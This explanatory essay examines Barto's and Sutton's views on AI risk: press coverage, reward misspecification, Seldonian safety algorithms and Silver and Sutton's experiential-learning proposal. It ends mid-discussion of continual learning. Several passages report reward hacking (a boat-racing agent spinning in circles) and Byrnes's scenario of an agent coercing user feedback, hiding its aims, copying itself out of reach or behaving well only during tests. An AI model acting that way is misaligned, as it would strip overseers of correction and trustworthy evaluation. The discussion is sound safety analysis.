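# Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on the risks of AI

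## Barto, Sutton and their joint interviews of 2025

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton are the computer scientists who founded modern reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties which ones work. On 5 March 2025 they won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and reporters asked them about the risks of AI. The Financial Times presented them as warning that companies were releasing AI unsafely. The same day the news site Axios, in *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, reported that both thought current fears about AI were overblown. Reconciling the two reports depends largely on knowing which man said what, and reporters were often careless about that.

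Animal trainers have used the basic idea of reinforcement learning for thousands of years, as the Association for Computing Machinery noted when it announced the award (ACM, 2025). A trainer waits until a dog happens to sit, then gives it a treat, and after enough repetitions the dog sits on hearing the word "sit". In reinforcement learning, a computer program takes the dog's place. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward signal, that measures how well it is doing. It learns to make the total of those numbers as large as possible over time, and it can start without any information about how its surroundings work or where the rewards are. This is hard because a reward may come long after the action that earned it. Barto and Sutton's best-known solution is temporal difference learning, in which the program learns to predict reward and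 then treats a rise in predicted reward as a reward itself, much as a dog gets excited when it hears the treat bag.

Barto and Sutton met through work on a theory that neurons behave like hedonists, seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Barto came to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher to study it, according to the university. As an undergraduate at Stanford, Sutton had searched the library for work on learning machines and found mostly pattern recognition. He told Communications of the ACM for *A Rewarding Line of Work* that animals "do things to get rewards." He became Barto's first doctoral student. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, came out in 1998 and is still the standard one in the field, with more than 75,000 citations by ACM's count.

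Barto retired in 2012. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a conversation with both winners in Communications of the ACM, he said he now reads what he likes and follows his former students' projects only a little. Sutton still works, as a professor at the University of Alberta and at Keen Technologies, a Dallas company that pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2017 to 2023.

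Reporters wanted Barto and Sutton's views largely because of chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system that first learns to predict human text. Developers then commonly train the model further with reinforcement learning, using people's judgements of its answers as the reward. ChatGPT therefore uses the two laureates' methods, though neither man regards it as his kind of AI. In a joint interview with the Associated Press, which the Daily Hampshire Gazette printed, they distinguished their work from large language models. Sutton described the choice as between learning from people's data and learning from an AI agent's own experience.

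### The Financial Times interview

The interview's headline was "Turing Award winners warn over unsafe deployment of AI models", according to the list of press coverage on ACM's award page. The interview has circulated widely through other outlets' summaries, which disagree with one another. Weatherbed's *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers*, written for The Verge, gave the fullest account of Barto's criticism of the companies. heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* covered more of the conversation, but its English text is a translation from German, so the quotations were translated out of English and back, and their exact wording is unreliable. TechSpot retold the interview loosely. Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025) is three short paragraphs, and Techmeme's *Turing winners Andrew Barto and Richard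 Sutton warn over unsafe AI deployment* is little more than a headline.

The table shows whom each outlet credited with each remark, whether quoted or paraphrased. A dash means the outlet left the remark out.

| Remark | Weatherbed | heise online | TechSpot | Slashdot | Techmeme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing software without safeguards is bad engineering | Barto | Barto | Barto | Barto | both |
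| The bridge comparison | both | Barto | both | Barto | – |
| Business motives or data centres | Barto | Barto | Barto | – | – |
| AGI as hype or an odd term | – | Sutton | Sutton | Sutton | – |
| Better AI needs a better understanding of the human mind or brain | – | Sutton | Barto | – | – |
| The world does not suffer from too much intelligence | – | Sutton | – | – | – |

Barto's complaint about safeguards is the best-documented part of the interview. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he said. According to Weatherbed, he added that engineers have developed their practice to limit the harm technology does, and that he does not see AI companies following it.

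Barto objected to the order in which companies release and test their products. Bridge engineers calculate the loads and check the structure before they let the public cross. A company that launches a product to millions and then repairs the faults they run into is using its customers to test it, which is the point of Barto's comparison with "building a bridge and testing it by having people use it". A translation in heise online leaves out the testing and has Barto likening the companies' conduct to building a bridge that people then use. In the remarks quoted, Barto does not specify which harms he had in mind or which safeguards would satisfy him. TechSpot mentioned models that invent facts and state them with complete confidence, but did not attribute the example to him.

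Barto also criticised the companies' motives. The plan of building huge data centres and charging people to use the software is driving the field, he said, and "that is not the motive that I would subscribe to." In Weatherbed's report, he contrasts business incentives with the advancement of AI research. But according to the line beneath the headline, the two men worry that companies care about profit and not safety. This small change turns a complaint about commerce into a warning about danger. Barto may well believe that firms in a hurry to earn money skip safety tests, but that is not the contrast he draws in the report.

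Sutton called AGI a strange term, since people have always been trying to understand intelligence, and dismissed the companies' talk of it as hype. He was still hopeful about what AI will bring. In heise online's version, he said that people could become less greedy and selfish and more aware of one another, and that of the many things going wrong in the world, "too much intelligence is not one of them". His quoted remarks do not address how the companies test their products.

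Reporters nevertheless attributed several criticisms to both men. According to heise online, both said that companies do not test enough and warned about the pace of development and the race to market. TechSpot wrote that "they" criticised ChatGPT as a money-making machine that will never lead to AGI. Neither outlet supports these joint attributions with a quotation from Sutton, and none of the five retellings directly quotes him making the complaint about safeguards.

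Techmeme's line illustrates how remarks come to be attributed to both men. It names both winners as the subject, then adds a sentence that other outlets attribute to Barto alone. Slashdot opened with a warning from both but quoted only Barto. It did the same with President Trump's proposed cuts to federal research funding, which both laureates criticised and Barto called "wrong and a tragedy". The bridge comparison is probably Barto's as well, since it continues his remark about engineering practice and the two outlets that credited it to one person named him.

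Sutton may still have agreed when the interviewer raised the point, and his contempt for hype would be consistent with a low opinion of how the companies behave. But anyone who cites this interview as evidence that Sutton criticized unsafe releases is relying on a reporter's summary.

The remark about the human mind is harder to attribute, because the retellings differ over its content as well as its speaker. In heise online's version, Sutton predicted that systems better than humans will come eventually, through a better understanding of the human brain. In TechSpot's version, Barto said that companies must understand the mind better before they can responsibly build systems with human-level intelligence. It would be striking if Barto had said this, since it is close to a demand that they hold off. Heise online's attribution looks likelier. It places the remark directly after Sutton's comment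 on AGI, and he expresses the wish to understand the mind throughout his other interviews, whereas TechSpot paraphrased loosely elsewhere. Barto began his career in brain research, though, so he would have been familiar with the idea. The sentence is not a safe basis for any claim about his views.

### Axios and the Associated Press

Axios interviewed Barto and Sutton together. The reporter paraphrased both as saying that current fears are overblown but that highly intelligent systems could cause significant upheaval as society adjusts. Sutton saw AGI as a chance to bring new "minds" into the world without waiting for biological evolution, and called this "a pivotal moment for our planet". Barto saw plenty of opportunity for AI to improve life and society, "assuming sufficient caution is taken."

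This does not contradict the Financial Times interview, which concerned how companies release their products rather than how much anyone should fear AI as such. A person can think that passenger jets pose no threat to civilisation and still object to an airline that skips its inspections. heise online made the same distinction, explaining that the winners were criticising the conduct of some AI companies, not warning of a doomsday scenario or a killer AGI.

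Weatherbed's article in The Verge puts Barto's words next to earlier warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two previous Turing laureates, and next to a 2023 statement by researchers and executives that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That statement was about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. None of the retellings of the interview quotes Barto or Sutton on that subject. A reader who learned of the interview from The Verge could easily conclude, especially given the word "again" in the headline, that the two had sided with Bengio and Hinton.

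Barto's optimism in Axios is also conditional, and he said in the Financial Times that he does not see the companies meeting a very similar condition. Together, the remarks express a fairly ordinary view for an engineer, that the technology could do a great deal of good if its makers took care, but that they are not taking enough care now.

The Associated Press interview is harder to reconcile with Axios. OrissaPOST ran the AP story, dated 5 March, as *AI pioneers who channeled 'hedonistic' machines win computer science's top prize* (2025). It reports that the two men "didn't always agree" on how to judge the risks of AI agents that constantly seek to improve themselves. Sutton dismissed concerns about AI's threat to humanity as overblown, a view Axios attributed to both men, but Barto disagreed: "You have to be cognizant of potential unexpected consequences."

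The AP and Axios reports are both journalists' summaries, but the AP's is better supported. Its quotation from Barto mildly conflicts with Sutton's dismissal, while Axios's quotation from Barto contains no judgment of anybody's fears. The word "overblown" fits Sutton. BetaKit reported, in a headline on ACM's list of coverage, that he called doomers, the people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, "out of line". Applying the word to Barto relies on one paraphrase that another interview contradicts. He may think the most dramatic predictions are exaggerated but still not dismiss the subject, in which case each reporter conveyed half of his view. His phrase "unexpected consequences" could refer to a faulty product or a system that nobody can control, and the AP did not quote him saying which he meant.

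The two headlines are compatible, because whether companies are careless is a separate question from whether AI itself is dangerous. The coverage probably also added to the apparent conflict by making the two men's views sound more alike than they were. Retellings of the Financial Times interview attributed Barto's complaint to Sutton as well, and Axios seems to have attributed Sutton's dismissal to both men.

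### Tools and minds

If the two do differ despite decades of shared work, their conversation with Communications of the ACM may help explain why. Asked about the most exciting developments in the field, Barto said that, speaking for himself, he could view much of reinforcement learning mathematically, "as a collection of engineering tools". He also talked about what it adds to dynamic programming, an older family of methods for working out the best sequence of decisions.

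In the same conversation, Sutton spoke of "making a mind" and distinguished learning from human data from learning from experience. He said large language models learn from human data. In his view, they mimic people, have no goals of their own, and can tell true from false only by what humans have told them. *Rich Sutton awarded A.M. Turing Award for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), from his institute, Amii, quotes him calling the mind "one of the few great goods in the universe", and in *AI's architect* (2025) he told MacPherson that AI is about understanding humanity. He told the AP that people are wonderful machines but not the "end product", and that the AI enterprise is an attempt to understand ourselves and to make things that work better. He added, "Maybe to become such things," a sentence that appears in the Daily Hampshire Gazette's version of the story but was cut from OrissaPOST's.

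The two views of the field suggest different worries. Someone who makes tools has an engineer's duties, including testing a tool before strangers depend on it, and Barto made his complaint to the Financial Times in those terms. Researchers who hope to make minds, and who count mind among the great goods, have less reason to regard a more intelligent being as a hazard in itself. They may even look forward to its arrival, and Sutton welcomes AI as humanity's successor.

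This is a conjecture, and parts of the same conversation count against it. Neither man was talking about risk. Sutton readily granted that reinforcement learning can be viewed as a set of tools, and pointed out that developers of large language models use them. Barto has also studied minds. He spent his early career asking whether neurons seek pleasure, and Sutton credited him with a key part in linking temporal difference learning to the brain chemical dopamine, whose signals the method explains fairly well.

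Their circumstances also differ, and might explain their different views of AI's risks as much as their philosophies do. Barto left the laboratory more than a decade ago and describes himself as a Luddite. Sutton still works on AI, the technology whose dangers reporters were asking him about.

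## Unwanted behaviour by learning machines in their books and papers

Barto and Sutton wrote about the risks of their own field seven years before the Turing Award interviews. The second edition of their textbook, published in 2018, closes with a section on the future of AI. Their joint authorship shows, without a reporter's account, that Sutton accepted the section's contents, but not which of them cared more about a given sentence.

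In their book, Barto and Sutton mention warnings that AI threatens society and even humanity, without estimating how likely that is. They write that such warnings "need to be heeded" for agents that act and learn in the real world, but the dangers they go on to describe are mostly familiar to engineers who work on aircraft or chemical plants. Sutton was more dismissive of the warnings in his 2025 interviews.

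### Misspecified rewards

One danger is a misspecified reward, a reward signal that a system can maximise through behaviour its designers did not want. Designers can seldom express everything they want as a number, so they pick something measurable that usually goes along with it, and the system learns to raise that measurement by whatever means it finds. In a boat-racing video game, an OpenAI program collected more points by spinning its boat in circles, on fire, than it could by following the course, and it beat human players' scores by 20 percent on average. Barto and Sutton cite an older example, "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story about a charm that grants wishes to the letter. They write that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen a system find an unexpected route to reward, and that the discovery is sometimes welcome because it solves the problem in a better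 way.

According to the textbook, people usually design rewards by informal trial and error, adjusting the reward if the agent learns the wrong thing. If they add extra rewards for steps that look useful, the agent may collect those and never reach the goal. The book also describes a more systematic method, which Barto had studied with colleagues. A computer tests many reward signals by letting an agent learn from each, then scores the results against a separate measure of what the designer wants. Their experiments confirmed that intuition is not always enough to pick a good reward.

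All of this requires that designers be free to fail and start again, because they do not find out how well a reward expresses their wishes until the agent has finished learning. Barto and Sutton therefore call careful design essential when nobody can check the agent's actions beforehand or easily interrupt it.

Learning itself can also do harm, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not know, and some will be bad. Bad actions do no harm in a simulator, but people are hard to simulate. Barto and Sutton hoped for applications in education, healthcare, transport and public policy, where the results depend on how people behave. They wanted agents to learn in the real world eventually, with the probability of harm "acceptably low".

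They looked for a way to do this in control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and automated chemical plants. Control engineers model a system carefully, check the model, test extensively, and use mathematics to show that a self-adjusting controller will stay stable. Barto and Sutton conceded that such guarantees are "never iron-clad", because they depend on assumptions that may be false. They nevertheless ranked adapting these methods among the most pressing tasks for research, and wrote that developers have an obligation to follow the best practices of similar technologies. Barto made much the same demand in a 2025 interview with his bridge comparison. The textbook is stronger evidence that Sutton has also accepted such a duty than any retelling of that interview.

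### Seldonian algorithms

Barto was already working on a safeguard of this kind. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed a new way of designing learning algorithms. Barto was one of its four authors, and the lead author, Philip Thomas, was his former student. A fuller version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), appeared in the journal Science, with Barto as third of six authors. The researchers named their invention the Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. It returns a solution only if the solution passes a statistical test against behaviour the user has ruled out.

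A standard learning algorithm looks for whichever solution scores best on some objective. Users who want to prevent a particular harm often have to build a penalty for it into the objective, and deciding how large to make the penalty takes expertise that a doctor or an admissions officer may not have. Thomas and colleagues move that work to the designer of the algorithm. The user states what counts as harm and how much risk is tolerable, and the designer must supply an algorithm that satisfies this condition:

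Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, which the algorithm a turns into a solution, a(D), such as a trained model. The function g measures the solution's unwanted behaviour, and a value of zero or less is acceptable. Pr means probability, and δ is the largest risk of failure the user will accept. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm may have at most a 5% chance of returning an unacceptable solution. That chance exists because the data might be misleading. It does not mean the solution may harm 5% of people, since the user sets that limit separately, in g.

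To meet the condition, the algorithm divides its data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate solution that performs well and seems likely to pass a test on the other part. The test uses separate data because a solution tends to look better on the data used to choose it. If the test leaves too much doubt about whether the candidate meets the condition, the algorithm reports "no solution found". The user may have asked for something impossible or supplied too little data. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website that Thomas runs, explains that the method does not require certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

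An example with numbers that are not from the paper shows how demanding the test is. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a program's advice does harm in less than 10% of cases. It checks the program with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. The hospital must add a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed harm rate, where n is the number of test cases and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 cases the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so the program passes only if it did harm in at most about 6.1% of them. With 100 cases the margin is about 12.2 points, so even a program that did no harm would fail. The hospital would need at least 150 cases for any program to pass.

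Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which usually gives narrower margins but assumes that averages follow a bell curve. With 100 cases and no harm observed, the margin would be zero and the candidate would pass. They call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

They tested the method on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exam scores to predict students' average grades over their first three semesters at university. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. A university that admitted applicants on such predictions would turn away some women who would have done better than men it accepted. The researchers then required the gap to stay within 0.05 points, with roughly 95% probability. Both versions of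 their algorithm met this requirement without ever reporting "no solution found". In another experiment, the task was to predict whether a student would average above 3.0. Their algorithms satisfied five definitions of fairness with little loss of accuracy, while two leading fairness programs each violated at least one.

The insulin experiment used reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before a meal, and too much drives their blood sugar dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The program had to learn settings for calculating the dose. Its user would only need to recognise low blood sugar in a day's record, not know which settings are dangerous. In 200 trials with a simulated metabolism, a standard algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm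 never did, and it improved on the original settings with one to five months of data.

In some trials the standard algorithm chose settings that were worse even by its own reward, presumably because it relied on estimates based on too few data. A better reward would not have prevented that mistake, but a test on fresh data can catch it. However, the guarantee was only that new settings would probably cause no more low blood sugar than the old ones, however much the old ones caused. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test its algorithm on real people.

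The method works only for harms that the user can define and measure. Thomas and colleagues say that they do not address behaviour the user never considered, so the owner of the monkey's paw would have had to foresee how each wish could go wrong. Future cases must also resemble the test cases, so the guarantee may no longer hold for a patient who takes up running. Rare disasters are even harder to guard against because they require so many test cases. To certify a harm rate below one in 10,000 with Hoeffding's inequality, a tester would need about 150 million cases without any harm. The exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would still require about 30,000.

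Barto's former laboratory has since developed versions for loan decisions and online courses, according to UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society* (2025). The researchers hope the method will allow machine learning in areas where people had thought it too risky, so they see testing as a way to release more AI as well as safer AI. It is uncertain how far Barto agrees, because Thomas cautions on the website that his co-authors may not hold the views he expresses there.

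### Barto on his own

Barto also wrote about safety on his own. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), an article for AI Magazine, looks back over 40 years in the field and ends with the challenges ahead. He retells the myth of King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his daughter to gold. He calls *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, a "broadside", which suggests some distance from its tone, but he takes seriously its point about machines that carry out wishes too literally. He writes that an agent in the physical world must do no harm "both during and after learning". He finds some comfort in engineers' long record of managing similar risks, and repeats that developers have an obligation to adapt their best practices.

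He repeated the textbook's argument under his own name, so it is reasonable to treat it as his own view. The problem persists. Van Roy (2025) also opens *Reward Learning* with Midas and calls such failures a chief concern of AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want.

By late 2025 Barto had little to add in writing. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, an essay in Communications of the ACM praising public research funding, he addresses the subject in only part of one sentence, which mentions methods "to mitigate the risks that online trial-and-error exploration can create." Elsewhere in the essay he says a process is exploratory because nobody can fully anticipate what it will find. He values this unpredictability in evolution and research as much as in machines, but it is also why exploration can be dangerous.

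### Correcting rewards through experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton predict that AI will soon learn mainly from its own experience, because human data can improve it only so much. They expect agents to pursue goals in the real world for months or years, with fewer opportunities for people to intervene. Barto and Sutton's textbook described careful reward design as essential under similar conditions.

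Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents may take people's jobs and may be harder to interpret once they stop thinking in human ways. They write that experiential learning "will increase certain safety risks" and that a safe transition will need more research. This is more cautious than what Sutton told reporters that spring, though some of the caution may come from Silver, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

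Silver and Sutton propose basing an agent's rewards on the results of its actions. Language models are often rewarded according to human judgements made before anyone has seen the consequences of their answers. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but an agent could learn from whether the user found the cake tasty. For a broad goal such as getting fitter, a neural network would combine measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the mixture over time. This resembles the textbook's automated search for rewards, except that the user's feedback, rather than the designer's own objective, decides which reward is best, and does so while the agent is already at work.

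They see safety advantages in an agent that keeps learning. It can cope when equipment breaks or society changes, and it can notice that people are upset and change course. People can also often correct a bad reward step by step. Silver and Sutton's example is Bostrom's imagined machine that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth. They say signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward before then. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", any more than when people set goals for one another.

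They also suggest that the slowness of real-world experience may limit how fast AI can improve itself, since a drug trial, for example, takes time to run. This limit applies only where learning depends on physical events. They report that the mathematics program AlphaProof, which did not have to wait for such events, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more.

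Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on alignment for this type of system, agreed with much of the forecast but argued in April 2025 that the proposal leaves alignment unsolved. Because an agent can influence a user's feedback, a capable enough fitness agent might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise and to report being happy about it. In his view, letting the system choose among a hundred measurements does not help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

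Byrnes accepts that correction by trial and error works today. When the boat spins in circles, programmers change the reward. He expects this approach to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems, but to fail once an AI can plan well enough to treat correction as another obstacle. Such an AI would have a reason to hide its aims, or to copy itself somewhere out of reach, before anybody became alarmed. The paperclip example assumes that people still control the reward when they start to object.

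Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there. One of the essay's readers suggested a defence that AI researchers might reasonably make, which is that while an agent's values are forming, it is too weak to coerce anyone without getting bad feedback, so it should learn not to try. This assumes that the agent would keep that lesson after it became strong. Nobody in the exchange, including Byrnes, proved whether it would, and Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function probably exists. Silver and Sutton claimed only that people can "often" correct a bad reward. Byrnes's argument is about the other cases, where a failure could be impossible to undo.

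### Testing first or correcting later

Silver and Sutton propose no test that an agent must pass before release, whereas a Seldonian algorithm returns a solution only after it has passed one. Either approach could fail when used to dose insulin. A pump that learned from its user's complaints would receive none from a user in a coma, and it would have to try doses with unknown effects while it was learning. A dose calculator that had passed a Seldonian test would avoid those early experiments, but its doses could become wrong when the user's habits changed, whereas a pump that kept learning might adjust.

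Developers could combine the two by testing every update before the agent adopts it. The insulin algorithm already compares new settings with the current ones. But the risks would add up over many updates. If each of 20 updates carried an independent 5% risk of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful update would be about 64%. Cutting the risk per update to 0.25% would keep the total below 5%, and under Hoeffding's inequality that takes only about twice as many test cases per update. However, the kind of agent that Byrnes describes could defeat both remedies by behaving well during the tests and hiding its aims from the people giving it feedback.

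## What each says about hype, present harms and human-level AI

Barto and Sutton also gave separate interviews, in which they seldom answered the same question. Barto talked mainly about what a learning system might do, while Sutton talked mainly about what people might do with AI or say about it.

### Systems that learn the wrong thing

Barto told WIRED that unwanted behaviour had been evident since the early days of reinforcement learning. He also said in the University of Michigan article *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing* that systems sometimes learn unexpected behaviour, not all of it good, and that people should know this and "use caution".

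Barto told Brodsky, a writer for IBM, that alignment was "a non-trivial problem" (*Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*). He hoped that reinforcement learning could direct an AI towards the values of the people using it, but added, "I don't have a prescription for it." He had already co-authored two papers on Seldonian algorithms, so he apparently does not think they solve alignment in general.

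Barto also told Brodsky that a system could have several reward signals instead of one, as different parts of the brain probably do. With a single signal, designers have to decide in advance how to weigh one goal against another. A care robot rewarded for the sum of its speed and gentleness, for example, can make up for rough handling by working faster. If the two signals stay separate, the designers can reject any behaviour that falls below a fixed standard of gentleness, however fast it is. They still have to choose the standard and find a good way to measure gentleness. Barto called the approach "really quite important" but did not claim it would solve alignment.

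Barto expects researchers to move towards groups of learning systems, each with its own rewards. He told Communications of the ACM that these systems might reward one another for progress towards a common goal, or might have different goals and conflicts of interest. Giving every system a perfect reward would not remove these conflicts. Two bidding agents can each serve their owner faithfully and still drive up the price one of them pays. Barto presented this more as a research topic than as a warning. He connected it with economics and game theory, and told Brodsky about an "unusual hypothesis" that the brain is a society of learning agents whose goals may differ.

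Sutton came closest to addressing the same question in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He argued that the world is "massively more complex than your mind", partly because it contains so many other minds. In his view, any agent will make mistakes because it has to rely on rough approximations, so it must keep learning and correct them as it meets new parts of the world.

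That is a good answer to mistakes that come from ignorance, but not to those that come from a misspecified reward. More practice would only have made the boat-racing program better at spinning in circles, so somebody had to change the reward. Sutton and Silver proposed a way to do that in their 2025 essay, but Sutton did not discuss it with Sequoia.

### Gullible users or careless companies

Sutton accepts that chatbots can do harm. According to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he said in March 2025 that people should be afraid of believing what tools like ChatGPT tell them, because language models make errors. But he called this "not really a problem with the technology" and blamed "people being gullible".

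Barto complained to the Financial Times about companies releasing software without safeguards, and he held them responsible. His comparison with bridges also applies to false answers, though he was not speaking about those in particular. Engineers know that some drivers will speed or overload their lorries, so they build bridges with a margin for it. By the same standard, a company that knows many users will believe a chatbot has to design for that.

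Sutton's answer fits advice he often gives. He told his institute that there are "no authorities in science" (Amii, *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, 2025). In July 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that young people should test claims for themselves, refuse ready-made answers and take responsibility for their own conclusions (金, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, 2026, a Chinese transcript of the interview). This is a good rule for researchers, who have the training to check what they read, but a patient asking a chatbot about a drug may have no way to check the answer.

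His own account of language models also makes it hard to clear the technology of blame. He has said that they can tell true from false only by what humans have told them. If so, a user who trusts a false answer misjudges a product that is in fact defective.

Sutton also told BetaKit that AI will make some jobs obsolete and create others, and that governments could do better at training people for the new ones. Neither Brodsky nor the University of Michigan quotes Barto on jobs.

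### Fears of catastrophe and signed statements

Sutton dislikes the term "AI safety". He told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown". His greatest fear is that people will make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed that fellow researchers had helped get their field "demonized inappropriately". BetaKit did not report why he thinks the concerns are overblown. His fear about scapegoating is not a reason to think so, because a warning can damage a field's reputation and still be justified.

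In 2023 Barto signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which The Verge mentioned beside his remarks in 2025. In its single sentence, the signatories call on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it does with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it, as did Philip Thomas, who led the work on Seldonian algorithms.

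Barto's signature is better evidence of his view of existential risk than anything reporters quoted him as saying two years later. Axios reported in March 2025 that he and Sutton both considered current fears overblown, but the Center for AI Safety still listed him as a signatory in January 2026. He could hold both opinions, since a signatory may think extinction unlikely and the popular stories about it exaggerated. But someone who wants governments to treat the risk like nuclear war does not dismiss it. The Verge's comparison with Hinton and Bengio therefore fits Barto much better than his quoted words alone would suggest, though it does not fit Sutton.

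Sutton seems not to have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI extinction. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* credits both Russell and Norvig with the standard textbook on AI, but calls Barto only "an author" of the one on reinforcement learning. Many people never sign open letters, so a missing signature alone would not show that Sutton disagreed with the statement, but his interview with BetaKit shows that he did.

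The one-sentence statement Barto signed contains no policy, so his signature does not show what he thinks should be done. Other open letters have included specific proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In 2025 it published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Someone could agree with the statement Barto signed and still oppose both measures. Whether he or Sutton signed either letter is a separate question.

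An earlier letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild enough that people who otherwise disagreed widely signed it. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The institute's list of prominent signatories includes neither Barto nor Sutton, but it covers only a small fraction of the more than 11,000 who signed.

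Sutton was also one of five authors, with Hinton, of *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), a November 2017 open letter to Canada's prime minister. They wrote that weapons which choose and kill their targets without meaningful human control "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". They asked Canada to support a ban and to work for a new international agreement, as it had done for landmines. In a comment released with the letter, Sutton said that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that "it is up to us to see that it is used wisely."

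Sutton still held this position in 2025, when he told BetaKit that he would not work on military AI and that "we shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI." Accounts of him as an enthusiast often leave this out. His refusal is a real restraint in a field that began partly with military money. The US Air Force funded the University of Massachusetts project where he and Barto first worked together.

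The letter also shows that Sutton does not object to every legal limit on AI. He and his co-authors wanted governments to ban these weapons, and they also praised Canada's spending on AI research. Sutton was concerned about what people would do with the weapons, much as he blamed users for believing chatbots. In Shanghai he again discussed danger in terms of misuse, and said that sharing advanced knowledge openly makes misuse less likely. He does not explain how in the transcript. Openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses, but it also reveals them to anyone who wants to exploit them.

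### Human-level AI as a goal

The two men disagree openly about whether anyone should aim for human-level AI. Barto told Brodsky, "I don't see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal." He distinguished this goal from trying to understand how human intelligence works, which has interested him since the start of his career. He saw practical benefits in narrower uses, such as robots that help people with disabilities and better treatment plans for patients whose care involves a long series of decisions.

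Sutton sees building a mind as a way to understand minds. He told Amii that he wants to "figure out how the mind works", and that he sees no reason he cannot succeed. He called AGI "the holy grail" of AI research, although he told BetaKit that he dislikes the term. In 2022 he and his colleagues Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme towards what he calls full intelligence.

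These remarks support the conjecture that Barto thinks of reinforcement learning more as a set of tools and Sutton more as a way to make minds. Barto called human-level AI a goal without much use, but that does not mean he considers it dangerous.

In March 2025 Sutton told BetaKit there was a one in four chance that someone would create human-like intelligence by 2030, and an even chance by 2040. His estimate has hardly changed since. In Shanghai in July 2026 he gave 2040 as the industry's median estimate, and said it could be wrong by ten years in one direction or twenty in the other. In a talk the same day he said AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

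Sutton is calm about AI even though he sees a one in four chance of human-level systems by 2030. Many people who worry about catastrophe would consider those odds reason enough to hurry, but he disagrees with them about what will happen when such systems arrive. Neither Brodsky nor the University of Michigan reports a date from Barto for human-level AI.

### Language models and Oak Lab

Sutton does not expect language models to lead to human-level AI. "I don't think that's the direction that's going to lead to full intelligence," he told BetaKit. In a lecture in Singapore, he predicted that people would come to see them as a "momentary fixation of the world", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. But he told Sequoia that they are "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, though language is only about 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence.

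His main objection is that they stop learning. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and developers normally fix those weights before releasing it. The model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but the weights stay the same. One of Sequoia's interviewers pointed out that the company behind the coding tool Cursor updates some of its models with data gathered from many users at once. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, agreed that this was an exception, but he wants a model that can learn from one person's use of it.

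That is difficult because a network trained on one new example at a time tends to lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when the network learns something new. He would also continually add new units with random weights and keep the useful ones, because a network loses its initial variety as it learns.

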